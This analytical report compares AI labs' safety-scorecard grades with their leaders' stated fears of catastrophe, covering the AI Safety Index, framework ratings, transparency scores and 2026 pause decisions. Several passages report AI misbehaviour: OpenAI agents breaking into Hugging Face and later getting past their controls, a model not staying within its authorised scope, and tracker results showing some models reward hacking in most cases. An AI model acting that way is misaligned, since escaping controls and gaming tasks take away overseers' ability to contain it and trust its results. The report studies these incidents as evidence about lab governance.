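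The published scores aren't broken down by indicator, so outsiders can't remove the indicators that reward warnings, but they can drop whole domains. A leader's attitude is most likely to affect the grade in two domains, Information Sharing and Existential Safety. With those left out and the remaining letter grades converted to numbers, the worried leaders' companies average 1.57 and the others average 0.55. Without the top three companies, the averages are 0.51 and 0.55. The indicators that reward warnings therefore did not create the gap, but it still depends on three labs.

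### Testing alone

Risk Assessment is the domain most relevant to safety practices, because the reviewers were told to grade tests that companies had run on their current models and to disregard promises. If a C+ counts as 2.3, a D+ as 1.3, a D- as 0.7 and an F as 0, the companies with worried leaders average 1.52 and the others 0.33. A ranking this favourable to the companies with worried leaders would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Without the top three companies, the averages are 0.35 and 0.33.

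The evidence given to the reviewers shows that the labs tested their models differently. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with weapons, and described how it drew out the model's abilities. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 questions on solving practical problems in virology. On other tasks, OpenAI compared the model with scientists who held doctorates. xAI reported Grok 4.1's results on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, but did not assign a risk level in the model card.

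Meta reported that its model Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It released the model after adding protections that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The documents published with DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral's Large 3 did not mention biological or chemical risk, and Z.ai gave no details of any such evaluation for GLM-5. Zuckerberg is the least worried about loss of control among the founders of the large American labs, yet Meta's D+ for testing is higher than the F given to the lab whose founder signed a call to ban superintelligence.

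Z.ai's F may reflect Chinese rules more than Zhang's views. China has no binding national regulation that explicitly covers frontier risks, and the Future of Life Institute warns that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with the state in other ways. DeepSeek has reportedly tested for self-replication without publishing the tests, so an F can reflect a lack of disclosure rather than neglect of safety.

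Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-source developers like itself, since businesses that download its models decide how to deploy them and can add their own safety controls. This objection may be fair for safeguards, because one of the Index's indicators measures whether a provider stops customers from training its protections away, which a company can't do once it has released the weights. But the objection doesn't explain the grade for testing, because a lab can evaluate an open-weight model for dangerous capabilities before release, when the test is more useful than it would be afterwards, and publish the result.

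### What the reviewers thought of leaders' words

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the reviewers concluded that companies' stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how the companies did business and what they asked of lawmakers.

The leaders of Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI are all in the worried group. The reviewers thought Google's political actions didn't match what Hassabis conveys in public, and described the company as largely uncooperative on policy. Musk personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but xAI stayed quiet on most policy questions. The reviewers also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. They faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a later California law, and for backtracking on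 legislation in Illinois within a month.

These complaints are mostly about lobbying, which matters less here than testing or safeguards. They also concern reassurances more than warnings, and a leader can sincerely fear AI while overstating how well his own company handles it. But the scores support the reviewers' caution. Companies whose leaders have warned or signed range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread of about two grade points and twice the gap between the two groups' averages. A founder's warning of catastrophe is therefore little help in predicting whether the company ranks near the top or the bottom.

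Dismissal looks more informative, since the reviewers considered Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies and it came last. But the two judgements are not independent, because the panel counted the dismissals against the company and advised it to engage with existential safety. One company is also weak evidence for a rule about sceptics, so it is worth looking at scorecards that include other sceptics.

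### Two scorecards with different methods

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the American government's voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded with excerpts from the commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two people scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

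No indicator in this study gives points for a leader's warnings of catastrophe, so it avoids the Index's circularity. However, many of the indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies could earn points for training workers or researching climate change. Companies that make neither images nor sound could still earn the points for watermarking them, which account for four of Cohere's 13 points.

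Stelling and colleagues rated the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The standard is deliberately demanding, and the median company scored 18%. Even a framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54%.

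| Company | Group in this comparison | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warned or signed | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | Warned or signed | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind) | Warned or signed | 77% | 20% |
| Inflection | Warned or signed, until March 2024 | 37% | Not rated |
| Stability AI | Warned or signed, until March 2024 | 37% | Not rated |
| xAI | Warned or signed | Not rated | 16% |
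| Microsoft | Others | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | Others | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | Others | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | Others | 53% | Not rated |
| Nvidia | Others | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | Others | 50% | Not rated |
| Palantir | Others | 47% | Not rated |
| Cohere | Others | 43% | 8% |
| Scale AI | Others | 40% | Not rated |
| Adobe | Others | 37% | Not rated |
| Apple | Others | 13% | Not rated |
| G42 | Others | Not rated | 24% |
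| Magic | Others | Not rated | 11% |
| Naver | Others | Not rated | 10% |

Mustafa Suleyman signed the 2023 extinction statement while he ran Inflection, which made a chatbot. Emad Mostaque signed that year's letter calling for a pause while he ran Stability AI, which makes image generators. Both men left in March 2024, only nine months before the study's cut-off, so most of what the scorers could credit dates from their time in charge. As before, the leaders in the other group range from sceptics to people who have said little.

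#### The White House commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places out of 16, with an average of 80%. Inflection and Stability AI, whose leaders were also worried, averaged 37%. Together, the five companies with worried leaders averaged 63%, against 49% for the other eleven. As in the Index, the group's higher average comes from three strong labs.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced AI. The six members average 74% and the ten other companies 41%. Comparing members only with each other holds membership constant, and all six have plenty of money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google average 80%, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft average 69%. Microsoft's chief executive had said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

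The difference is larger for red-teaming, the commitment most relevant to catastrophe. Its three indicators are whether a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, whether it has outsiders do so, and whether this testing covers all the dangers the White House listed, from biological weapons to self-replication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together earned eight of nine possible points, and the other three members together earned four. Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger.

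This is the best evidence in any of the scorecards that leaders' beliefs matter among companies with similar resources. It is still modest, since chance alone would put those three companies in the top three of the six one time in twenty. The six also differ in more than their leaders' opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI exist mainly to build frontier models, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had large businesses before they had any such models.

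Among companies outside the Forum, there is no sign that leaders' beliefs affected safety scores. Cohere's 43% is slightly above the average for non-members, although Gomez had called debates about extinction absurd in the year his company signed. Cohere earned a point for outside red-teaming but none for testing its own models, covering all the listed dangers, or protecting its model weights. Inflection, led by a founder who had signed the extinction statement, earned no red-teaming points.

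#### The twelve frameworks

Companies with worried leaders also have higher framework scores on average, 26% against 16%. A ranking this favourable to them would occur by chance about 6% of the time, much as in the Index. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only company left with a worried leader is xAI, and its 16% equals the average for companies without one.

Stelling and colleagues score Meta one point above Google DeepMind, the reverse of their order in the Index. They explain that Meta describes concrete scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it free to decide later. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates labs on a wider range of practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The order of two large labs can reverse depending on whether graders consider only written promises or also research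 and testing.

Cohere came last with 8%, earning 12% for treating risks and between 5% and 7% for the other groups of criteria. These low scores fit Gomez's doubts about the dangers that most frameworks address, but his opinions may not be needed to explain them, since thin frameworks seem common among smaller developers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10%, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, scored 11%.

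The rating covers only companies that published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had promised one in Seoul but published none. Adding them with a score of zero lowers the averages to 21% for companies with worried leaders and 14% for the others. It also gives the two labs the same score, although one's founder signed the superintelligence statement and the other's dismisses the risk.

A written framework may also be a poor guide to conduct. Musk's xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, so it gets credit for a promise it did not keep. The raters also have a stake in the results, since they work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the ratings.

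SaferAI's rating doesn't independently confirm the Index, because SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Index's Safety Frameworks domain. The Index's reviewers did their own grading, but two sets of graders using the same questions are likely to agree.

### Testing what the models do

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker that tests the models directly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

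All four companies have leaders who have warned of catastrophe, so the warnings don't explain why one model cheats in less than 1% of cases and another in most of them. A single test can also give a lopsided picture of a lab. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it reads, failing 2.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model ranks first.

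Open-weight models generally did worse on the tracker than closed ones, and those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking. Reward hacking and hijacking are only loosely related to mass casualties, but they are relevant to whether a model stays within the limits its operators set. iAfrica reports no results for Mistral or Cohere.

### The companies nobody scored

SSI appears on none of these lists because it has no released model or known framework to grade and did not exist when most companies signed the White House commitments. Cohere is missing from the Index, and Mistral is missing from the White House study and the framework rating. No scorecard therefore covers the companies of all three founders whose views differ most sharply.

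Leaving out SSI favours the companies with worried leaders. If the Institute's reviewers had given it a zero because they found almost nothing public, the average for those companies would fall from 1.70 to 1.41, and the chance of a ranking as favourable to them as the new one would rise from 6% to 18%. Adding Cohere as well, just below Mistral and above SSI, would lower that chance to 12%. These scores are hypothetical, and SSI's would mostly measure secrecy, but they show how much adding two small companies could change a comparison of nine.

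A broader bias comes from choosing companies for their success. A lab gets into the Index mainly by building one of the best models, which takes billions of dollars and a large staff, and the same money pays for testers, outside evaluators and long system cards. The Index includes worried leaders like Amodei and Altman but not worried founders whose labs stayed small or failed. Inflection and Stability AI are the closest examples, and they scored 37%. Including more such labs would probably lower the average for worried leaders. The average for sceptics might fall too, since small labs with sceptical founders are just as scarce in the Index, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

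## What happened when leaders, views or circumstances changed

The scorecards compare labs that differ in many ways at once. Following a single lab over time removes some of those differences, because its history, its home country and usually its founder stay the same. If a lab's safety practices change while its leader's stated belief stays the same, something else must explain the change, such as a shift in the lab's finances, its staff, the law or its record of accidents.

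The belief may still matter in such a case. A founder could fear loss of control for years without acting on it, then stop a training run on the day an AI agent escapes. The escape would explain the timing, and the fear might explain why the founder stopped the run instead of fixing the fault and carrying on. Testing this would require seeing how a founder without that fear responded to the same event. Something close to that comparison became possible in the summer and autumn of 2026.

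### Comparing two editions of the AI Safety Index

For the December 2025 edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers grade eight companies on 35 indicators. By the next edition, in Summer 2026, two reviewers had left and a new one had joined, and the Institute had added Mistral and two indicators, on serious incidents and military work.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | What its leaders said in the meantime |
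|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Amodei's warnings grew sharper |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Altman mixed confident forecasts with proposals for safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Hassabis kept warning |
| Meta | D | D+ | Zuckerberg is not known to have changed his view; a new AI chief had warned of misuse |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Nothing new known after Zhang's signature in October 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Little |
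| xAI | D | F | Musk kept warning |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Its founder rarely speaks in public |

Between the two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. These changes in rank make the changes in score look larger than they were. The companies in places four to seven all had a D in the winter, and on the Institute's scale a D covers only scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3. xAI's score did fall, from at least 1.0 to 0.65. Meta's rose to 1.32, a gain of between 0.02 and 0.32. Meta overtook xAI and Z.ai, whose scores had both fallen, so it could have climbed two places while barely improving. Mistral was new to the ranking but came last, so it moved no other company down.

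OpenAI's lower grade may also reflect a small change in score, since its 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. With two reviewers gone and two indicators added, differences of this size are weak evidence that a company changed. xAI's drop is the clearest change among the American labs.

### xAI

Musk did not soften his warnings while xAI was falling. In November 2025 he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans". In spring 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all".

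xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025, and the reviewers found some useful material in it, including thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. But they found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release, no defined authority to make that decision, and no advisory, audit or oversight body. Suppose testers found on a Thursday that a new Grok model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and the launch was on Friday. Nothing in the framework would tell them who had to stop it. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and gave the framework a D.

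They also found that xAI had no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and that it had made little effort in its tests to draw out what the models could do. The Institute found no commitment by xAI to notify governments of serious incidents. It saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and advised xAI to build a substantial one. Outsiders judge staffing mostly by publications and announcements, so xAI could have safety staff they don't know about. But a large team would probably have had a more visible effect on the company's tests and policies.

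xAI did not answer the Institute's survey for the Summer 2026 edition, though it had answered before. Most of the questions cover things companies rarely publish, with 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release and three on the use of models inside the company. By not answering, xAI gave up a form of disclosure, while Musk's opinion of the danger stayed the same.

The largest public failure involved images. The reviewers cited reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced child sexual abuse material on a mass scale, and that people had used it to make fake nude pictures of others, including minors. They gave xAI an F for Current Harms, a grade only Mistral shared in that domain. The overall score is the average of six domains, so the 0.23 points that separate xAI from Z.ai amount to about 1.4 points in one domain, roughly the difference between an F and a D+. The scandal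 alone could have kept xAI out of fifth place, but not out of fourth, because closing the gap to Meta would have taken about four more points in one domain, the difference between an F and an A.

These images are a grave harm, but they fall outside this report's definition of catastrophic risk, and a founder who fears a machine takeover may not think much about image filters. Sutskever made the same distinction when he contrasted nuclear safety with content moderation. The scandal is still evidence of how well xAI controls its products, because Grok runs on xAI's own service, where the company can block requests. Its failure to stop such easily foreseen abuse gives little reason to trust its filters against rarer kinds.

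xAI's safety practices got worse even though Musk had given some of the industry's earliest and loudest warnings about AI. His fear was constant, so it can't explain the decline. Pressure to catch up with rivals is one possible explanation. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, and warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back. There is no public evidence that xAI's managers made a comparable choice.

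### Meta

Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta and xAI both had some of the worst grades on the Index in the winter. By the summer they had moved in opposite directions, and Meta had changed the people in charge of its AI.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November 2025. The Institute had described him and Zuckerberg as offering the strongest counter-argument to existential risk among the major companies. Alexandr Wang now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most advanced models. Before joining Meta, Wang co-wrote a paper on superintelligence and national security, in which he and his co-authors warned that rogue actors could use superintelligent systems to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure. The paper is unusually useful evidence of his beliefs because he published it before he had Meta's interests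 to defend.

Meta then rewrote its safety framework. In the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the company:

- covers more catastrophic risks, including loss of control
- promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, which will cover accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion
- promises to report how well its models keep to that specification
- will assess the danger of using its models internally, and give the authorities summaries where appropriate

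Meta also ran more internal and external tests and offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws related to catastrophic risk. The reviewers noticed the change in attitude and credited the company with starting to engage with frontier risks.

They were less impressed by other parts of the record. Meta had not published the promised specification by June 2026. It does not disclose its framework's thresholds, and the framework gives the board no power over releases and deals poorly with chemical and biological weapons, which Wang's paper had singled out. Meta also weakened its earlier commitment to pause. Its grade remained an F for Existential Safety, the domain where a leader's worry about superintelligence might be expected to show first.

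Zuckerberg has controlled Meta throughout, so his opinions can't explain why the framework changed unless they changed too, which could be why he chose Wang. The case is better evidence about the people a founder appoints than about the founder's own views. It fits the research on ordinary firms, which found that employees' politics were a better guide than the chief executive's.

Meta's strategy changed as well. Wang has described the goal as a personal superintelligence, an assistant that knows its user intimately, and said that people "aren't going to hire us for the job if we're not doing it responsibly". This is a commercial argument for safety that a manager with no fear of bioweapons could also make. It applies best to privacy and reliability. A customer choosing an assistant has little reason to ask whether the company tested it for help with pathogens, so customer demand explains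 Meta's extra work on catastrophic risks less well than it explains the rest of the company's record.

New laws could explain that part. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California's SB 53 covers the internal use of models, and Meta's promise to give the authorities summaries is the sort of measure a company writes with such a law in mind. But xAI fell despite similar legal pressure. The laws may have prompted much of Meta's new text without explaining why Meta did more with it.

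Wang's arrival, the new product and the new laws came within about a year of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A good test would be whether Meta still runs demanding biological tests if Wang leaves or another product replaces the personal assistant.

### Anthropic

Anthropic weakened its promises within weeks of its founder strengthening his warnings. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to wield it. The Future of Life Institute calls the essay Anthropic's sharpest public warning to date. Amodei was also at least 90% confident that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a data centre would exist within ten years.

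In February Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if its safety measures proved inadequate, whatever its rivals did. In the new version, several of the earlier commitments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. It will consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do.

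Anthropic's reason was the collective action problem. If one lab stops while the others go on, the dangerous models arrive anyway, and the lab that stopped has less influence over how they arrive. The argument is serious and consistent with Amodei's fears. The benefit of a lone pause depends on how far ahead the lab is. A lab a year ahead of its rivals could delay the arrival of a dangerous capability by pausing for six months, but a lab level with two rivals could not.

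The Index's reviewers replied that such conditions defeat the purpose of a promise. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found that OpenAI had also left itself room to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its commitment to pause, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitment. If every lab will be strict only when the others are, none has to go first. The reviewers wanted labs to remain committed to pausing regardless of what their competitors did.

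Anthropic's critics are right that a promise to stop only if everyone stops is easy to make and gives rivals little idea of what a lab will do. Anthropic is also right that a promise it would break under pressure is no better. A conditional promise could still work if labs knew what would trigger a pause, what would end it, and who would decide. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing in June 2026, but the Institute found that neither proposal settled those points, and neither company offered to move first.

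The policy that dropped the pledge also commits Anthropic to outside audits of whether it follows its own procedures, and a reporting policy revised that February gives staff more ways to raise suspected violations. In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, which suggests that its objections were sincere. Doubts about the company's military work remained. Asked in June about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

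The Index barely reflected these changes. Anthropic had the top score, 2.64, in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, and it scored 2.66 a year later. An average over so many indicators can hide the loss of the most important promise in a company's framework.

Anthropic's promises did not tighten in 2026, which suggests that greater fear does not always produce stricter practice. Beliefs could still explain this, because a founder who expects powerful AI soon and distrusts his rivals might hurry. But if fear can lead to either a stricter or a weaker pledge, knowing that a founder is afraid does not help predict which he will choose.

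### OpenAI

Altman's public tone had softened in 2025, and his statements in early 2026 were mixed. At a summit in India in February, he forecast that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, and said we would probably need superintelligence to work out new ways of governing it. OpenAI also published proposals in 2026 for "containment playbooks", plans for dealing with rogue AI systems that copy themselves and cannot easily be recalled.

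OpenAI's testing improved relative to its rivals' while Altman sounded calmer. The company took the lead in Risk Assessment in the Summer 2026 Index because it had a wider range of tests and more outside testers. One weakness was that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It also said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

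In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, endorsed the option of slowing development if others did too, but OpenAI did not slow down then. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI then paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. OpenAI attributed the slower pace to Astra's growing cyber capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic ζητεί ανεξάρτητους ελέγχους και διεθνείς κανόνες για την ΤΝ* (2026).

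In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its agents got past its controls. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, Reuters reported, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker, iAfrica reported. The pauses may have contributed to this result, but it may also reflect ordinary improvement, since OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

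Government pressure also held releases back. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess it. The general release came on 9 July. Anthropic had received a similar directive about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. In these cases the restraint came from officials and had little to do with the two chief executives' opinions.

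Events explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses much better than Altman's beliefs do. He had moved from alarm to optimism and then endorsed a conditional slowdown, and OpenAI made no comparable pause during that time. The pauses came after agents broke out and a model failed a test.

His beliefs may have affected how OpenAI responded. Mensch blamed the same incidents on poor design and supervision, which suggests that he would fix the containment and carry on. OpenAI fixed its containment but also paused some of its work in the meantime. However, Mensch was not responding to an attack by his own agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI had to answer to customers, regulators and courts. Any firm in that position might have paused some work, whoever ran it.

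### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up. He pointed to early signs of AI improving itself and to the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic scientist, Jacob Coxon, had resigned days earlier, warning that labs were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

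In 2023, Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense. He explained, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, while current ones provide far more evidence of how they fail. He now argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within six to twelve months AI could direct swarms of agents able to take over large parts of the internet.

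His first step was for labs to give outside evaluators access comparable to employees'. The leading companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards and pace, and governments would eventually seek a global agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

For the essay, every founder was asked roughly the same question in the same week, so the replies are easier to compare than remarks made over several years.

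| Leader | Reply to the essay | What the company did or promised by October |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Wrote it | Pledged embedded evaluators; signed the White House Accord |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Agreed | Pledged embedded evaluators; signed the Accord; paused again |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Called it the right path, with details to settle | Google signed the Accord |
| Musk (xAI) | "Dario is right" | Signed the Accord |
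| Nadella (Microsoft) | Backed outside auditors | No new measure known |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Blamed commercial motives for some of the tension over safety | Signed the Accord |
| Mensch (Mistral) | "Don't pace" | Let state authorities and security firms test Large 4 before releasing its weights |
| Gomez (Cohere) | Called the coordination a cartel | No new measure known |

Stated beliefs predicted the replies well. The four leaders who had warned of catastrophe supported Amodei, and the two who had dismissed the idea of a machine takeover did not. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the exception. He had played down the danger of AGI but backed independent auditors, while insisting that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

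Commercial position also predicts most of these replies. TecnoAndroid notes that a company in the lead has an interest in freezing positions, while for a European company trying to catch up, every month of delay matters. Musk fits this explanation poorly, because he endorsed the slowdown even though his lab was behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In July he had already suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, which would also give a trailing lab an early look at its rivals' work.

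Gomez objected to the politics more than to caution. Karadeglia and Lord report that he told an investment summit that Amodei's request to loosen antitrust law should raise red flags. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had more reason than most to fear the leading labs' agents, but he also objected to a few labs making decisions about safety in private. So someone can reject the plan because he distrusts the people behind it, whatever he thinks of the danger.

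Governments did not take up the plan either. Trump dismissed the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Leaders' beliefs were much less useful for predicting what their companies did next. Of the four labs whose leaders endorsed the essay, only Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything. Within a month of "Don't pace", Mistral's outside testing of Large 4 began to look a little like what Amodei had asked for, though Mistral chose the testers and hoped to sell to some of them.

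On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although their chiefs had given Amodei quite different answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists four voluntary commitments, under which each company should monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and have both report to an independent committee of its board. *AISN #83* expresses doubt that this goes much further than what frontier labs had already promised. It suggests that the most important part may be an agreement to meet regularly and set standards, which could serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

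The Accord would be a real change for xAI and Meta, though. The Index's reviewers had found that xAI lacked any oversight body and that Meta's board had no power over releases. A board committee that receives outside assessments would partly fill both gaps, although the Accord gives it no stated power to stop a launch. A better measure of the two companies than anything their leaders said in September will be whether those committees exist a year from now and whether one ever delays a model.

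## Customers, money and law as the explanation

Most of the chief executives who responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown did so as their commercial positions would predict. A lab's customers, finances and distance from the frontier could each affect its safety practices differently. The law also makes labs harder to compare, because the rules a lab must follow depend on its size, market and models.

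### What business customers ask for

The best evidence about customers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

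The team contacted 23 developers. Seven wrote reports on their flagship models, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise.

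The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Only part of the drop reflects greater secrecy, because the team had replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | Main customers | Flagship's weights | Total score | Computing power | Risks |
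|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Businesses | Closed | 72 | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Open | 66 | 22% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Both | Closed | 46 | 0% | 60% |
| Google | Both | Closed | 41 | 11% | 20% |
| Amazon | Businesses | Closed | 39 | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI | Both | Closed | 35 | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | Both | Open | 32 | 44% | 20% |
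| Meta | Consumers | Open | 31 | 22% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Both | Open | 26 | 11% | 0% |
| Mistral | Both | Closed | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Consumers | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Both | Closed | 14 | 11% | 0% |

The last two columns give each company's scores on the indicators for the computing power behind its model and the model's risks. Mistral counts as closed here because its flagship at the time, Medium 3, did not have open weights.

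Wan and colleagues sorted the companies by what they sell, counting a company as selling to businesses if it lets other firms' software use its model for a fee but has no consumer phone app. The four business-only companies average 68, the seven that serve both markets average 30, and the two consumer companies average 23. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's faults, so it has more reason than someone choosing a chatbot to ask where the training data came from and how the developer tested for bias.

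Whether a developer releases its model weights explains less. The five developers whose flagship models have open weights average 50 and the eight others 35, but IBM and AI21 account for the whole gap. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30.

The business sellers' higher scores may partly reflect that all four wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. But Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote theirs and average only 36, so writing a report doesn't account for the difference alone. Amazon is harder to reconcile with the business-customer explanation, because it sells to businesses but scored 39, below Anthropic and Google.

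IBM and Writer may also have less to hide, because a cheap model trained on carefully chosen material is easier to describe in public. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 to $8 million. The companies thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it, perhaps because they regard it as a competitive advantage. Copyright lawsuits also give many developers a reason to keep quiet about their data.

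### Sceptics who disclose the most

The heads of the highest-scoring companies do not talk about AI risk as Amodei does. AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI* (2025) reports that Krishna discounts the idea of AI overlords and favours small models for most organisations. Business Today's *'$1.5 trillion bets': IBM CEO sounds alarm on AI spending* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he gave current technology a 0 to 1% chance of reaching AGI.

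AI21's founder, Yoav Shoham, worries that AI is unreliable. He said that a business tool that is brilliant 95% of the time but talks nonsense the other 5% is useless. Globes headlined its interview with him *Yoav Shoham: AI isn't too smart, it's too dumb*. Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* takes its title from a remark he made to an interviewer. May Habib, who runs Writer, has made no known public warning of extinction.

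These three companies average 78. The four whose leaders have warned of catastrophe (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) average 34, and Musk's xAI shares last place. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, most of the companies with worried leaders did better. A company can evidently disclose a great deal even if its founder dismisses catastrophic risk.

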